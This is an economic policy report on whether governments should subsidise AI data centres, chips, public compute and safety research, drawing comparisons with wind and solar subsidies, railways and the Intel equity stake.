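A programme that rents chips to university researchers is more likely to pay for work that would not otherwise happen, because few universities can afford thousands of advanced chips. The same money spent on tax relief for Amazon or Microsoft would mostly fund projects they had already planned. The public programmes are also small beside private spending. The European fund is worth about 3% of what four American companies plan to invest in 2026.

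### How much private money is available

Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Their combined total is up to $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion in 2025. The four companies are likely to spend $7.6 trillion on AI infrastructure from 2026 to 2031, according to *Who Pays for AI's Buildout?* (LeFlore, 2026), written for Better Markets, a group that campaigns for tighter financial regulation.

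The four companies plan to spend as much about every 25 days as the Energy Department's loan programme had paid out in total by February 2026.

One of the main arguments for energy subsidies, that good projects could not find the money, is weaker for AI. Wind developers ran short of investors during the financial crisis, but large AI projects have no comparable shortage. If a company can already pay for every data centre it expects to be profitable, extra public money is likely to replace private investment.

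The money is less secure than it appears from the totals. Technology companies used to pay for their data centres out of profits, but they now borrow much more. According to LeFlore, Meta financed a huge data centre in Louisiana with $27 billion of debt that doesn't appear on its balance sheet, and nine companies have about $3 trillion of such commitments between them. OpenAI depends on outside money far more than Amazon or Microsoft do. In 2025 it committed to more than $1 trillion of infrastructure deals, while it expected revenue that year in the tens of billions. A government guarantee would have mattered much more to OpenAI than to companies that can borrow cheaply on their own.

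Private spending on this scale would also make some subsidies very expensive. If only a third of the $740 billion had qualified for the 35% credit that OpenAI requested, the credit would have cost the treasury about $86 billion in 2026 alone, more than a quarter of what the federal wind and solar credits were on course to cost over ten years.

### Does AI resemble early wind and solar?

Horowitz claimed in 2025 that AI resembles wind and solar in their early years, which he called "a speculative bubble kept alive only through taxpayer largesse". He also said that a technology as good as AI's backers claim would thrive without favours.

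Early solar depended on subsidies. In 2008 the subsidy made up almost 90% of what a German roof owner earned from new panels, and very few people would have bought them without it. A data centre that is exempt from a 6% sales tax and deducts the full cost of its equipment immediately saves roughly 8% of that cost. Losing those tax breaks would reduce profits, but a company that expects a good return could still afford to build.

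Horowitz supports the first claim by noting that seven large technology companies had spent $560 billion on AI in 18 months and earned $35 billion from it. He concludes that such numbers "make no sense without government intervention". But a company may invest far ahead of its revenue because it expects customers later or fears falling behind its rivals. Its investors may turn out to be wrong, in which case AI is a bubble created by private money, as the telecoms boom of the late 1990s was.

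Revenue has also grown quickly since he wrote. Benjamin Todd estimates in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue had reached $100 billion a year by July 2026. The industry still spends far more than that, so the investment could yet prove excessive, though it would be hard to blame that on a tax break worth 8%.

The second claim is wrong as a general rule, because a valuable technology can need help if its owners can't charge for some of the good it does. American wind power needed a tax credit partly because coal and gas plants didn't pay for their pollution, and the credit was probably well worth its cost. Whether AI has large benefits of this kind is a separate question, and we can't answer it by looking at a company's profits.

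Accepting public support doesn't show that a company needs it. Ford took a federal loan for work it would largely have had to do anyway. A profitable company will take any tax break a state offers, just as a household that was already going to buy solar panels will take the rebate.

Horowitz's two claims are also hard to reconcile. If AI survives only because of subsidies, most of the investment in it would not happen without them. If AI would thrive without subsidies, they achieve very little, and the objection is that the money is wasted. The evidence fits the second possibility better. That is a good reason to oppose the subsidies, but it doesn't show that AI is a bad technology.

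### How many data centres do the tax breaks attract?

The best-known estimate for a single state suggests that the tax breaks lead companies to build some data centers they otherwise wouldn't. But one critic quoted in Common Dreams' *Trump Pushes AI Data Centers on Public Land* (2026) calls the tax breaks a windfall for companies "building what they would build anyway".

JLARC estimated in *Data Center and Manufacturing Incentives* (2019) that 90% of the investment by companies using Virginia's exemption would not have come to Virginia without it. That is far above the 2% to 25% of location choices that such incentives typically decide, according to the economist Timothy Bartik's review of 30 studies, *"But For" Percentages for Economic Development Incentives* (2018).

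Data centres may be more sensitive to tax than other businesses. Servers make up much of their cost, and a company can serve many customers equally well from Virginia, Ohio or Texas. Most rival states also offer an exemption, so a state without one is at a disadvantage. Still, the 90% is an estimate of what companies would have done without the exemption, which no one observed. Northern Virginia's dense fibre network and existing data centres would have kept some companies there even with the tax.

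To see how much the answer matters, take a state that gives up $600 million of tax on $10 billion of equipment:

| Share of investment due to the exemption | Investment gained by the state | Exemption per added dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1bn | 60 cents |
| 90% | $9bn | About 7 cents |

The same law looks nine times as expensive in the first row as in the second. The usual $600 million figure also overstates the state's loss, because the state could not have taxed equipment that would have gone elsewhere without the law. With 10% additionality, the state would have collected tax on the other $9 billion, so it loses $540 million. With 90%, it loses $60 million.

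Even at 90%, a state can lose money. JLARC found that Virginia's exemption brought back about 48 cents of state revenue for each dollar of tax it waived. That figure leaves out wages and profits, so it doesn't prove that Virginians were worse off. But most of the jobs come during construction, and many of those workers would have found other work.

In *Money Lost to the Cloud* (2016), Good Jobs First calculated that 11 large data-centre subsidy deals had cost almost $2 million per job. This is a fair reply to politicians who defend the deals as job creation, since data centres employ few people once they open. But it doesn't show how much of the investment happened because of the subsidies.

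### A data centre that moves is not a national gain

JLARC asked what Virginia gained, which is very different from what the country gained. If $8 billion of the $9 billion in the 90% case would otherwise have gone to Ohio, Virginia gained $9 billion of investment but the United States gained only $1 billion. The exemption then costs 60 cents for each dollar of investment that is new to the country, the same as in the 10% case.

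When a tax break leads a company to choose Virginia over Ohio, the country gains a little if the Virginia site has cheaper power or lower building costs, and can lose if the site is worse. If the two sites are about equally good, Ohio's loss cancels most of Virginia's gain, and the company keeps the tax saving.

Each state still has a reason to keep its exemption. If Virginia alone ended its own, companies could move to Ohio. The two states could collect the tax without losing companies to each other only if both ended their exemptions together. The AI Now Institute therefore wants federal law to ban all state and local tax breaks for data centres.

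No good study measures how much AI investment the exemptions add nationwide. Wind power offers a rough guide, since wind investment rises by about 1.3% for each 1% fall in cost. If data centre investment responded as strongly, a 6% saving on equipment would account for about 8% of it, and the exemption would cost about 78 cents for each dollar of added investment. The true response may be weaker for now, because chips and grid connections are in short supply and a tax break may only help one company outbid another for them.

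### Power loans and chip factories

The federal loan for Three Mile Island looks like support for a project that was already going ahead. The plant's owner, Constellation Energy, announced the restart in September 2024, when Microsoft agreed to buy the power for 20 years. The loan came more than a year later. Constellation could probably have borrowed from a bank on the strength of the Microsoft contract, so the loan's main effect was to lower its interest bill.

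The Texas loan is similar in that transmission-line owners can borrow easily, because they can normally recover approved costs from their customers. If the federal loan lowers the interest rate by one percentage point, it saves about $33 million a year. Much of that saving may reach ordinary electricity customers, so counting the whole $3.26 billion as a subsidy to AI would be misleading.

The evidence that subsidies lead to extra investment is stronger for chip factories. Some companies blamed delays to their American factories on uncertainty about federal funding, while others cited a shortage of skilled workers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act*. Analysts cited by ITIF expect the United States to have 28% of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips by 2032, up from almost none in 2022. Companies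 could have built those factories in Taiwan or South Korea, so a subsidy that attracts them adds to investment in the United States.

Part of the credit is still a windfall. The 35% rate applies to factories that open after 2025, including many that companies began when the rate was 25%. The increase gave the owner of a $10 billion factory under construction an extra $1 billion for a decision it had already made. Moving a chip factory to the United States also benefits the world much less than it benefits the United States. A factory that moves from Taiwan to Arizona makes much the same chips, usually at a higher cost, though buyers may value a supply that a war in Asia would not cut off.

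## Does AI share the features that made some energy subsidies pay?

As with solar power, what one AI company learns soon makes the technology cheaper for everyone. The comparison is weak in most other respects. AI's effects on people who don't buy it could be good or bad overall, its chips lose value much faster than solar panels, and it already has a large market. The comparison is stronger for AI safety research, which private companies have reasons to neglect.

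### AI's effects on outsiders could be good or bad

Hahn and colleagues attribute about three-quarters of the American wind credit's benefits to lower pollution, which helps people who never buy wind power.

Much of AI's benefit goes to people who pay for it. If a law firm buys a chatbot that saves its staff time, the firm keeps the saving and the developer gets the fee. That benefit doesn't by itself justify a subsidy, since the firm already had a good reason to buy. The case for a subsidy is stronger when the results reach people who paid nothing, as when AI helps a mathematician prove a theorem that anyone can use. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a series of short findings from a research group that tracks AI, 25% of the mathematics papers posted online in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April. About 6% credited it with a substantial contribution. These figures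 measure how often mathematicians use AI, not how much faster mathematics advances as a result.

AI also does harm that its buyers don't pay for. Grimm's *Compute für alle* describes a project in Utah that has ordered 700 gas-fuelled generators with a combined capacity of 1.75 gigawatts. If a 100-megawatt data centre ran entirely on gas power that emitted half a tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, it would emit about 440,000 tonnes a year. At $193 a tonne, the climate damage would come to about $85 million a year. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) calculates that a data centre of that size with recent chips earns nearly $200 million a month when it opens, or about $2.4 billion a year, so the damage would be less than 4% of revenue.

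Misuse and accidents could matter far more, but they are much harder to value. Polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos found no detectable rise between June and September 2026 in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. This is mildly reassuring about everyday crime, but polls taken three months apart would not measure the risk of a rare disaster.

Under the formula for the marginal value of public funds (MVPF), the value of subsidizing AI depends heavily on whether these effects are good or bad. Suppose AI already gets tax breaks worth 8% of its price, and use rises by 1.3% for each 1% fall in price, as wind investment does. If each dollar of AI use gives outsiders 20 cents of benefit, another dollar of public spending produces about $1.14 of benefits, before counting any learning. If each dollar of use does 20 cents of harm instead, that spending produces only about 67 cents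 of benefits, and the government would do better to hand out cash. Nobody has estimated AI's effects on outsiders well enough to say which case is more realistic.

### Why AI keeps getting cheaper

Learning by doing was the other main argument for solar subsidies, and AI prices have fallen even faster than solar prices. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured what it cost to reach a given score on standard tests between April 2024 and November 2025. For each model, they multiplied the number of tokens it used (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) by the lowest price on offer. They then estimated how the cost changed over time for models with the same score:

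log(cost) = β0 + β1 × (transformed score) + β2 × time

One study estimated how quickly the cost of AI models fell for a given test score. It focused on models that no earlier model had beaten on both cost and score, since a careful buyer would choose those. The cost fell by about 80% a year on a test of graduate-level science questions and by about 92% a year on a competition mathematics test. Solar panels have become about 12% cheaper each year.

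The estimates are imprecise. The 90% confidence interval for the science test runs from a 2.4-fold to an 11.5-fold fall each year. For a software engineering test, Gundlach and his co-authors had too few models to rule out no fall at all. Epoch AI once estimated that prices were falling 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Its *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) says this estimate did not account for models that write out long chains of reasoning, and suggests a 5-fold to 10-fold fall, which is similar to the range for the science test.

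To find out where the savings came from, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies can offer the same open-weight model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. Any extra fall in price among all models then reflects thinner profit margins. Dividing out the fall in hardware costs, about 30% a year, leaves the part due to better algorithms. Multiplying the three parts gives the total fall:

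| Source of the yearly fall in cost | Science test | Mathematics test |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| More competition | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| **Total** | **5.3-fold** | **11.7-fold** |

"Algorithms" here covers every technical improvement outside the hardware, including better training data and small models trained to imitate large ones. Most of these improvements seem to come from research rather than from experience selling AI. Some may still come from learning by doing, because engineers who serve millions of users find cheaper ways to run a model. Price data alone can't show how much each contributes.

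A learning curve wouldn't show whether wider use made AI cheaper either. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. If total use grew as quickly while the cost of a given ability fell 5.3-fold, the fitted learning rate would be 53%, compared with about 20% for solar. The curve would look the same if research had produced the whole improvement. This is Nordhaus's objection to learning curves, and it applies more strongly to AI than to solar because so much research is happening at the same time.

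Learning would add little to the case for subsidising data centres, even on the generous assumption that AI costs follow solar's learning curve. If governments paid for 3% more computing than the world would otherwise have had, costs would fall by about 0.9%. Better algorithms reduce costs by that much every three days, at the rate Gundlach and his co-authors estimate.

The best AI is also getting more expensive to run, even as any given level of ability gets cheaper. The cost of using the top-scoring model on these tests rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, because the best models are larger and use more computation on each question. A kilowatt-hour from a new solar panel is the same product as one from an old panel, but many AI users keep moving to a better and more expensive product. Gundlach and his co-authors warn that only rich organisations may be able to afford the best models.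 That would strengthen the case for helping university researchers, although each year's best model soon becomes affordable.

### Cheap Chinese models and the comparison with solar panels

*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, reports that most Chinese AI developers let people download their models and charge much less than foreign competitors. Luong argues that wide adoption helps the developers improve their models, which attracts more users. Sinolytics' *China's cheap AI flood* reports that one DeepSeek model costs 28 cents per million tokens of output, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 costs $25. That 89-fold gap is between a budget model and a flagship, and a more typical discount is 60% to 90%.

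Americans have begun to switch to Chinese models. The chief technology officer of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, started using Moonshot's Kimi K3 for many daily tasks within days of its launch in July 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (2026). Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that companies had been moving to cheaper Chinese models before the launch. In August, OpenAI announced price cuts of 80% and 20% on two models, and Anthropic dropped a planned price rise. *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, 2026) attributes both decisions to Chinese competition, so people can benefit from Chinese models without using them.

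Digitec, an online magazine run by a Swiss retailer, calls this "AI dumping" and compares it to China's exports of cheap solar panels. The comparison has some support. China cuts electricity bills by up to half for some of its largest data centres, according to Chatham House's *Low-cost Chinese AI models forge ahead, even in the US* (2025), much as Chinese cities helped panel makers. As with solar, foreign users get a cheaper product and foreign competitors earn less.

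But cheap electricity can explain only a small part of the discount. In the data centre model that Phillips-Robins and his co-authors built, a 50% rise in electricity prices reduces the lifetime value of an American data centre by about 2%, so a 50% cut should add roughly as much. Chinese data centres may use more power for the same work, but hardly enough to explain a discount of 60% or more. Osaji (2026) argues more convincingly in *China Is Running a Different AI Race* that developers find it hard to make money from models that people can run without them, so they need to keep their own costs low.

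AI also spreads more easily than solar panels do, since another copy of a free model costs almost nothing. Even with panels, Gerarden found that 86% of the extra ones resulting from innovation under German subsidies went to other countries. A buyer who wants a Chinese panel has to import it, but an American company can download a Chinese model and run it on servers in Virginia. The hosting income then stays in the United States, and the Chinese developer may earn nothing.

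American companies pay for much of the expensive early work. Large US technology companies invested about $400 billion in 2025, while China's main internet companies spent about $57 billion, according to IEEE ComSoc's *China's open source AI models to capture a larger share* (2026). Chinese models trail the best American ones by about seven months on average. American shareholders are therefore somewhat like German electricity customers in 2008, though the shareholders chose to take the risk.

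A government that wants to help the world could count this rapid spread as a reason to pay for AI research, but one that wants to keep its own companies ahead would be paying for a lead that may last less than a year.

### How long a chip earns money

Bridle and Beaton assumed that solar panels last 25 years. Technology companies typically assume that AI chips last about six years, and spread the cost over that period in their accounts. If the chips don't last that long, the companies are making less profit than they report. The investor Michael Burry estimates that the largest companies will understate the cost by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028, according to Fortune (2025). The research firm Alpine Macro disagrees, partly because better software can also speed up older chips.

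The evidence now suggests that AI chips physically last longer than three years. *Lifespan of AI Chips*, from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), argues that heat and electrical stress wear them out within one to three years, but Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, traces that claim to a single post quoting an unnamed engineer. At one American research centre, 448 of Nvidia's A100 chips ran for 895 days and 608 of its newer H100s for 146 days, and staff had to replace only six of them. Google's cloud business kept another type of chip in service for nine years. The head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server, according to the software engineer Sean Goedecke.

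However, Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) makes the stronger argument that a chip that still works may not earn much. If a data centre has limited power and a new chip does many times more work per watt, the owner may make more money by replacing the old one. The price of renting an H100 had fallen from over $8 an hour to about $2.10 by December 2025, and the article predicted that H100s would become uneconomic in data centres with limited power once newer chips were widespread.

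That hadn't happened by September 2026, when H100s rented for about $2.75 an hour, according to Zeoli. Six-year-old A100s still rented for $1.02 to $1.58 an hour, more than the roughly 40 cents an hour they cost to run. Their rent had fallen by about 18% a year since 2020. At that rate, a chip would rent for 37% of its original price after five years and 14% after ten.

How quickly a chip recovers its cost therefore depends heavily on when it is bought. Zeoli calculates that an H100 bought for $40,000 in 2023 would recover its cost in about 17 months and earn about $101,000 over six years after running costs, half of it in the first two years. A chip with the same price that earned $12,000 in its first year, roughly what an H100 earns now, and 18% less each year after that would take more than four and a half years to recover its cost. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, notes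 that a chip can stay in use and still earn less than investors could have made elsewhere.

Chips lose value quickly, so they are a poor purchase for a government until people are ready to use them. Solar panels installed too early still produce power for decades, but chips left idle for two years can lose the most valuable part of their lives. A public computing centre also needs new chips every few years, so a single grant doesn't keep it up to date. However, a badly timed chip purchase ties up public money for a much shorter time than Germany's solar subsidies, under which the country will still be paying in 2029 for rooftop panels installed in 2009. A computing centre's buildings and grid connections also keep their value longer than its chips.

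### The case for public compute

The case for subsidizing an early market is much weaker for AI than it was for solar, because the leading AI companies already have large revenues and can pay for a lot of computing themselves. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023.

The strongest case for public money concerns people and places that this market serves badly. The United States had about 75% of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025 and the European Union less than 5%, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. They argue that the countries with the data centres will influence who controls AI and how people use it. They expect more repression if authoritarian governments lead, and a higher risk of catastrophic accidents because such governments tend to hide failures.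 A company deciding whether to build in Texas or Abu Dhabi has little reason to consider these risks. If they are right, data centres in allied countries benefit people other than their owners and customers, as clean power does.

Grimm adds an economic argument for building data centres in Europe. German manufacturers might use AI to run robots that need an answer almost instantly, and a data centre across the Atlantic could be too slow. Engineers would also gain skills at local data centres that they could later use to build computers for universities. These benefits are plausible, but no one has measured them.

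Yet Phillips-Robins and his co-authors, like Grimm, advise governments not to spend public money on ordinary data centres. They think it matters more to get them running quickly. In the Phillips-Robins model, a typical 100-megawatt data centre in the United States is worth about $10 billion over its life. Various setbacks would reduce that value as follows:

| Change | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| A one-year delay | $543m |
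| Electricity prices double | $441m |
| State tax breaks end | $338m |
| A moderate tariff on servers | $172m |
| The immediate federal tax deduction ends | $61m |

A government that gets a project running a year sooner can therefore do more for its owner than most American states do with tax breaks, and at little cost to taxpayers. The researchers acknowledge that the exact figures depend on many assumptions about rents and construction. But Europe's programme shows how moving slowly can leave a government behind. In June 2025 the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in its "gigafactories", while OpenAI's site in Texas received its first chips. By December the Texas site had about 100,000 chips, and the Commission had not yet issued a formal call for proposals.

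Grimm would rather have national governments speed up permits and grid connections. Germany made data centres meet strict efficiency limits and reuse waste heat, although the EU directive behind its law required only that they report their energy use. Faster approval does harm, however, if it weakens rules that protect neighbours or the climate.

The case for spending is stronger when the money pays for researchers to use computers they could not otherwise afford. In 2024 Air Street Press, the publishing arm of an investment firm, proposed that governments ask whether private companies would do the job anyway, whether an ally already offers the same thing, and how likely that ally is to cut off access. It also proposed that they ask whether they could realistically become independent and would spend enough to succeed. Quaero, a French and German search engine, did badly on such tests. It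 had about €400 million to compete with Google, and its French and German teams began to clash within a year and later split.

Air Street Press thought that computing for researchers and young companies passed. At the time, British researchers had access to fewer than 1,000 A100 chips. The firm invests in young technology companies, so it could benefit from part of this advice. But the case for researchers also fits the Chinese evidence that solar subsidies achieved far more when they paid for research than for installation. Giving university teams time on public computers is closer to a research subsidy, as long as they publish what they learn.

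### Railways and fibre-optic cables as better precedents

A general subsidy for data centres would add little to a huge market and pay for chips that lose most of their earning power within several years. Some writers therefore think other kinds of infrastructure are a better comparison for AI than solar power.

Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (2025) uses nineteenth-century American railways as its comparison instead. From 1862 Congress gave railway companies alternating square miles of public land along their routes and low-interest 30-year loans. The companies also sold private bonds backed by the same assets. The land became more valuable once trains arrived, so the companies profited from the growth their railways caused. They then charged high rates to farmers in towns with only one line, sometimes twice as much per unit of weight as on a longer route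 with competition. Congress set up a regulator in 1887 to stop unfair treatment of customers.

Railways are in some respects a better comparison for AI than solar is. They were large private projects that many other businesses came to depend on, and the main danger of subsidising them was that their owners would gain too much power. That raises the question of what access the public should get in return for its support. Solar subsidies raised this question much less, because no panel maker could stop its rivals from using sunlight.

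But AI users have more choices than a farmer with one railway line. They can often switch to another model within days, and the cheapest may be one they can download. The comparison works better for chips and data centres, which are scarce and have few owners. While one customer is using a chip's capacity, nobody else can use it. Brookings describes computing capacity as something that people can share without using it up, but this is true only of data and algorithms. A railway track also keeps its value far longer than a chip.

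If algorithms keep improving as fast as they have, a government that subsidizes AI could pay for much more computing than anyone turns out to need. Revolving Door Project's *Should The Government Subsidize Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) compares AI to the fibre-optic cables that companies laid in the dot-com boom, before engineers learned to send much more data through each one. It also cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which said it had trained a leading model for less than $6 million. That figure is contested, and one estimate puts the true cost at up to $1.3 billion, but the concern about overbuilding is reasonable.

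So far there is little sign of a glut, since the cost of renting chips rose in 2026 and some suppliers ran out of capacity. People also use more AI when it gets cheaper. When Tencent and Nvidia offered free versions of their models, the amount of text going through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, rose by about 150% in a week. If demand did collapse, AI would leave less behind than the telecoms boom did, because chips lose value even while unused, whereas spare cables could still be put to use years later.

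### Research that makes AI safer

Public support for AI safety research is a separate question, because much of the benefit goes to people who don't pay for the work. If a company spends $50 million on a way to detect when a model is deceiving its users, it can publish the method and let rivals use it for free, or keep it secret and leave their models no safer. Companies do pay for some safety research, since they can lose customers when a model misbehaves. But they have less reason to pay for research that mainly protects strangers or makes a competitor's model safer.

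In *Differential Technology Development* (2022), Jonas Sandbrink and four co-authors argue that governments should speed up risk-reducing technologies relative to risk-increasing ones. A protective technology can make another technology safer, defend people against its effects or serve as a less harmful substitute. Low-carbon energy is one of their examples, so solar subsidies already fit the policy they recommend.

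This approach avoids the hardest problem with subsidising AI in general, which is judging whether AI does more good than harm overall. A government can conclude that safer AI is better than dangerous AI without settling that question. Phillips-Robins and his co-authors reason similarly about countries. They want democracies to gain ground on their rivals, rather than a faster build-out everywhere.

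Safety research also resembles early solar power because the field is small enough for modest sums to matter. In July 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on keeping advanced AI under human control. That is 2% of the £750 million Britain has promised for a supercomputer in Edinburgh. Another £15 million would double the fund, whereas no government could come close to doubling private spending on data centres. A useful safety method also doesn't wear out like a chip, although it may stop working on more capable models.

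The results of safety research are much harder to measure than those of solar subsidies. Researchers can meter the electricity from a solar programme and estimate how much pollution it prevented, but they can't observe the accidents that successful safety research prevents. If a disaster would cost £1 trillion, the £15 million fund would break even by reducing the chance of that disaster by 0.0015 percentage points. No study could detect such a small change, so nobody can prove whether the fund paid back.

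Some projects could also make AI more dangerous. Training models on human ratings of their answers began partly as safety research, but it also made chatbots much easier to sell. A government that pays for such work may speed up the technology it hoped to make safer. It may also pay for research that a profitable company would have done anyway.

Funders can still check some intermediate steps. They can hide faults in test models and see whether a new method finds them, or track how many rival developers adopt the method. They can also compare teams that narrowly won a grant with those that narrowly missed one, to see how much of the research went ahead without public money.

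| Feature | Does the comparison with solar and wind hold? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Effects on outsiders | Unsettled | Clean power reduces pollution; AI has research benefits, emissions and risks that nobody has reliably added up |
| Learning by doing | Unsettled | AI gets cheaper much faster, but Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the fall on the science test to better algorithms |
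| Gains that spread to others | Holds, and may be stronger for AI | Chinese models follow American ones by about seven months, and anyone can download many of them |
| Long-lived equipment | Fails | Chips can run for seven to nine years, but A100 rents fell by about 18% a year |
| Early market | Fails for large companies; partly holds for researchers | OpenAI and Anthropic earn $100 billion a year, while many universities can't afford enough chips |
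| Safety research | Holds, but success is harder to measure | Rivals and the public share the benefits, and small sums can expand the field |

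## If governments do back AI, who should bear the losses and share the gains?

A government that lends to a risky AI company should usually get a share of the gains if the company succeeds, because interest alone covers the losses from very few failed loans. A warrant, which gives the government the right to buy shares later at a fixed price, is a simple way to do this. But warrants offer little protection if the whole AI industry slumps, so the government also needs to limit how much it lends and how far its borrowers depend on the same customers.

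### Mazzucato's case for public shares

When the government backed Solyndra and Tesla, it bore Solyndra's loss but took no share of Tesla's gains. Mazzucato wants to avoid repeating this with AI. She says public institutions that fund AI should keep a stake in the results, through shares, licensing or ownership of data. She points out that taxpayers have already taken some of the early risk. In the 1970s the military research agency DARPA paid for work on speech recognition, decades before companies could make money from it.

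Some of her details about Tesla are wrong. She puts its share price at around $9 in 2009, but the shares only began trading publicly in 2010. She gives a range of $258 to $479 for 2013, several times the actual price when Tesla repaid its loan. She also writes that the government would have received about three million shares only if Tesla failed, but it could also have exercised its warrant if Tesla had survived and repaid slowly.

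At her 2013 prices, the warrant would have been worth $0.8 billion to $1.5 billion, more than enough to cover the loss on Solyndra. At the actual price, it would have covered about half of that loss. Her argument is still sound, but one success would not have paid for everything that quickly.

One objection to taking equity is that the government already shares in a company's success by taxing its profits. This is a good reason not to demand equity in return for funding basic research that any company can use. It is less convincing for a loan to a single company, because competitors pay the same tax rate without asking taxpayers to cover a possible default.

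### What the government got from Intel

The US government's stake in the chipmaker Intel shows how public ownership can work. In August 2025 the government agreed to buy 433.3 million shares, or 9.9% of the company, for $20.47 each, according to Intel. It paid with $8.9 billion in grants that Intel had won but not yet received. The shares were trading at $24.80, so the government had a paper gain of $1.9 billion on the first day, Fortune (2025) reported.

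The government got no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. It also got a five-year warrant for another 5% of the company at $20 a share, but can use it only if Intel's stake in its own chip-manufacturing business falls below 51%. The deal also freed Intel from sharing profits on an earlier $2.2 billion grant and ended the government's right to claw that money back.

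Intel issued 275 million shares to the government and put another 159 million in escrow, according to its *Earnings (Loss) Per Share and Stockholders' Equity*. The government receives the escrowed shares as Intel performs and is paid for work under a programme to make secure chips for the military (Intel, 2026).

The government's full stake in Intel was worth about $61 billion in June 2026 but $24 billion by November 6 (Phillips, 2026, *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*). Even at the lower price, the paper gain was about $15.5 billion, or 15 times the total losses of the Energy Department's loan programme.

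This is an excellent financial return so far, but it isn't evidence that the stake led Intel to build more. Intel had already won the grants, and under the new deal the government paid some of them sooner and with fewer conditions. In exchange for shares, the government gave up part of its power to enforce Intel's promises.

### Can a government be a passive owner?

Opponents of public stakes worry that politicians will use them to direct companies. The Intel deal lends some support to this worry. Stan (2026), in *‘Rejection will have consequences’*, describes court papers in which a Commerce Department lawyer warned Intel against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The board's minutes describe the terms as unattractive, but the directors approved the deal two days later. President Trump had called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign earlier that month.

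A shareholder is suing, claiming that the board gave in to extortion. Intel's lawyers reply that the board negotiated and won better terms, including immediate payment of the grants. A hearing is scheduled for December 10, 2026.

The contract gives the government no right to be consulted about Intel's decisions. But before Intel announced a $15 billion share sale in August 2026, Tan called the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, who approved of the idea, according to Semafor's *Lip-Bu Tan sought US blessing for Intel’s stock sale* (2026). The call suggests that a stake can give officials influence that the contract doesn't mention, though it doesn't prove interference, because chief executives often talk to their largest shareholder. Intel has also warned investors that the stake could hurt its foreign sales and that later political leaders could change the deal, as Tom's Hardware's *Intel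 warns shareholders that the US government's 10% stake could hurt* reports.

The other worry is that a government will rescue a company because it owns part of it, since a government with shares has more to lose if the company fails. The US government became a shareholder in the carmaker General Motors only when it rescued the company during the Great Recession. It put in nearly $50 billion for a stake of about 60% and lost roughly $10 billion when it sold the shares, according to Fortune (2025).

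### The proposals for OpenAI and Anthropic

The plans for AI companies would go further than the Intel deal, but they are still only plans. In October 2026, Trump was still undecided about taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, saying "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan (2026), *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested that leading AI companies each give the public 5% of their shares (Moon (2026), *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, citing the Financial Times).

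A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would impose a one-time 50% tax, paid in shares, on the largest AI companies and put the shares in a public fund, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. It would apply to AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. A seven-person commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would represent the public, according to Fortune (2026).

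Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay every American $1,000 a year from a 5% dividend. That dividend would total $350 billion, which does come to about $1,000 per person. But the private shareholders who own the other half would get the same dividend, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year. That is almost as much as Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest in 2026, and OpenAI was still making large losses in 2025.

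Neither proposal pays taxpayers for taking a particular risk. Altman's is a gift and Sanders's is a tax, and either could go ahead without government support for AI. Both would make the government a part-owner of companies it regulates. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) raises this conflict. If a new safety rule cut the value of a $1 trillion company by 10%, the public would lose $5 billion on a 5% stake and $50 billion on a 50% stake. Politicians who had promised voters a yearly payment might hesitate to pass the rule.

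Sanders sees public influence as a benefit because he wants Americans to be able to slow AI down. The outcome would depend on whether the commission cared more about safety or dividends. A government that wants only the money could hold non-voting shares through a fund that its regulators don't control.

### Two reasons to say no

In a January 2026 letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused the company of privatising profits while looking for ways to make the public pay for its failures (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests*, 2026). OpenAI had reported a loss of $13.5 billion for the first half of 2025 and was committed to spending nearly $1.4 trillion over eight years. It was also paying its employees an average of $1.5 million each in shares.

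Warren calls tax credits and loan guarantees "important tools" for critical industries, but says they shouldn't leave taxpayers with the risk while executives and investors get rich. Part of her letter concerns the guarantees that OpenAI had already disowned, but OpenAI's request to extend the chip-factory tax credit to data centres still stood.

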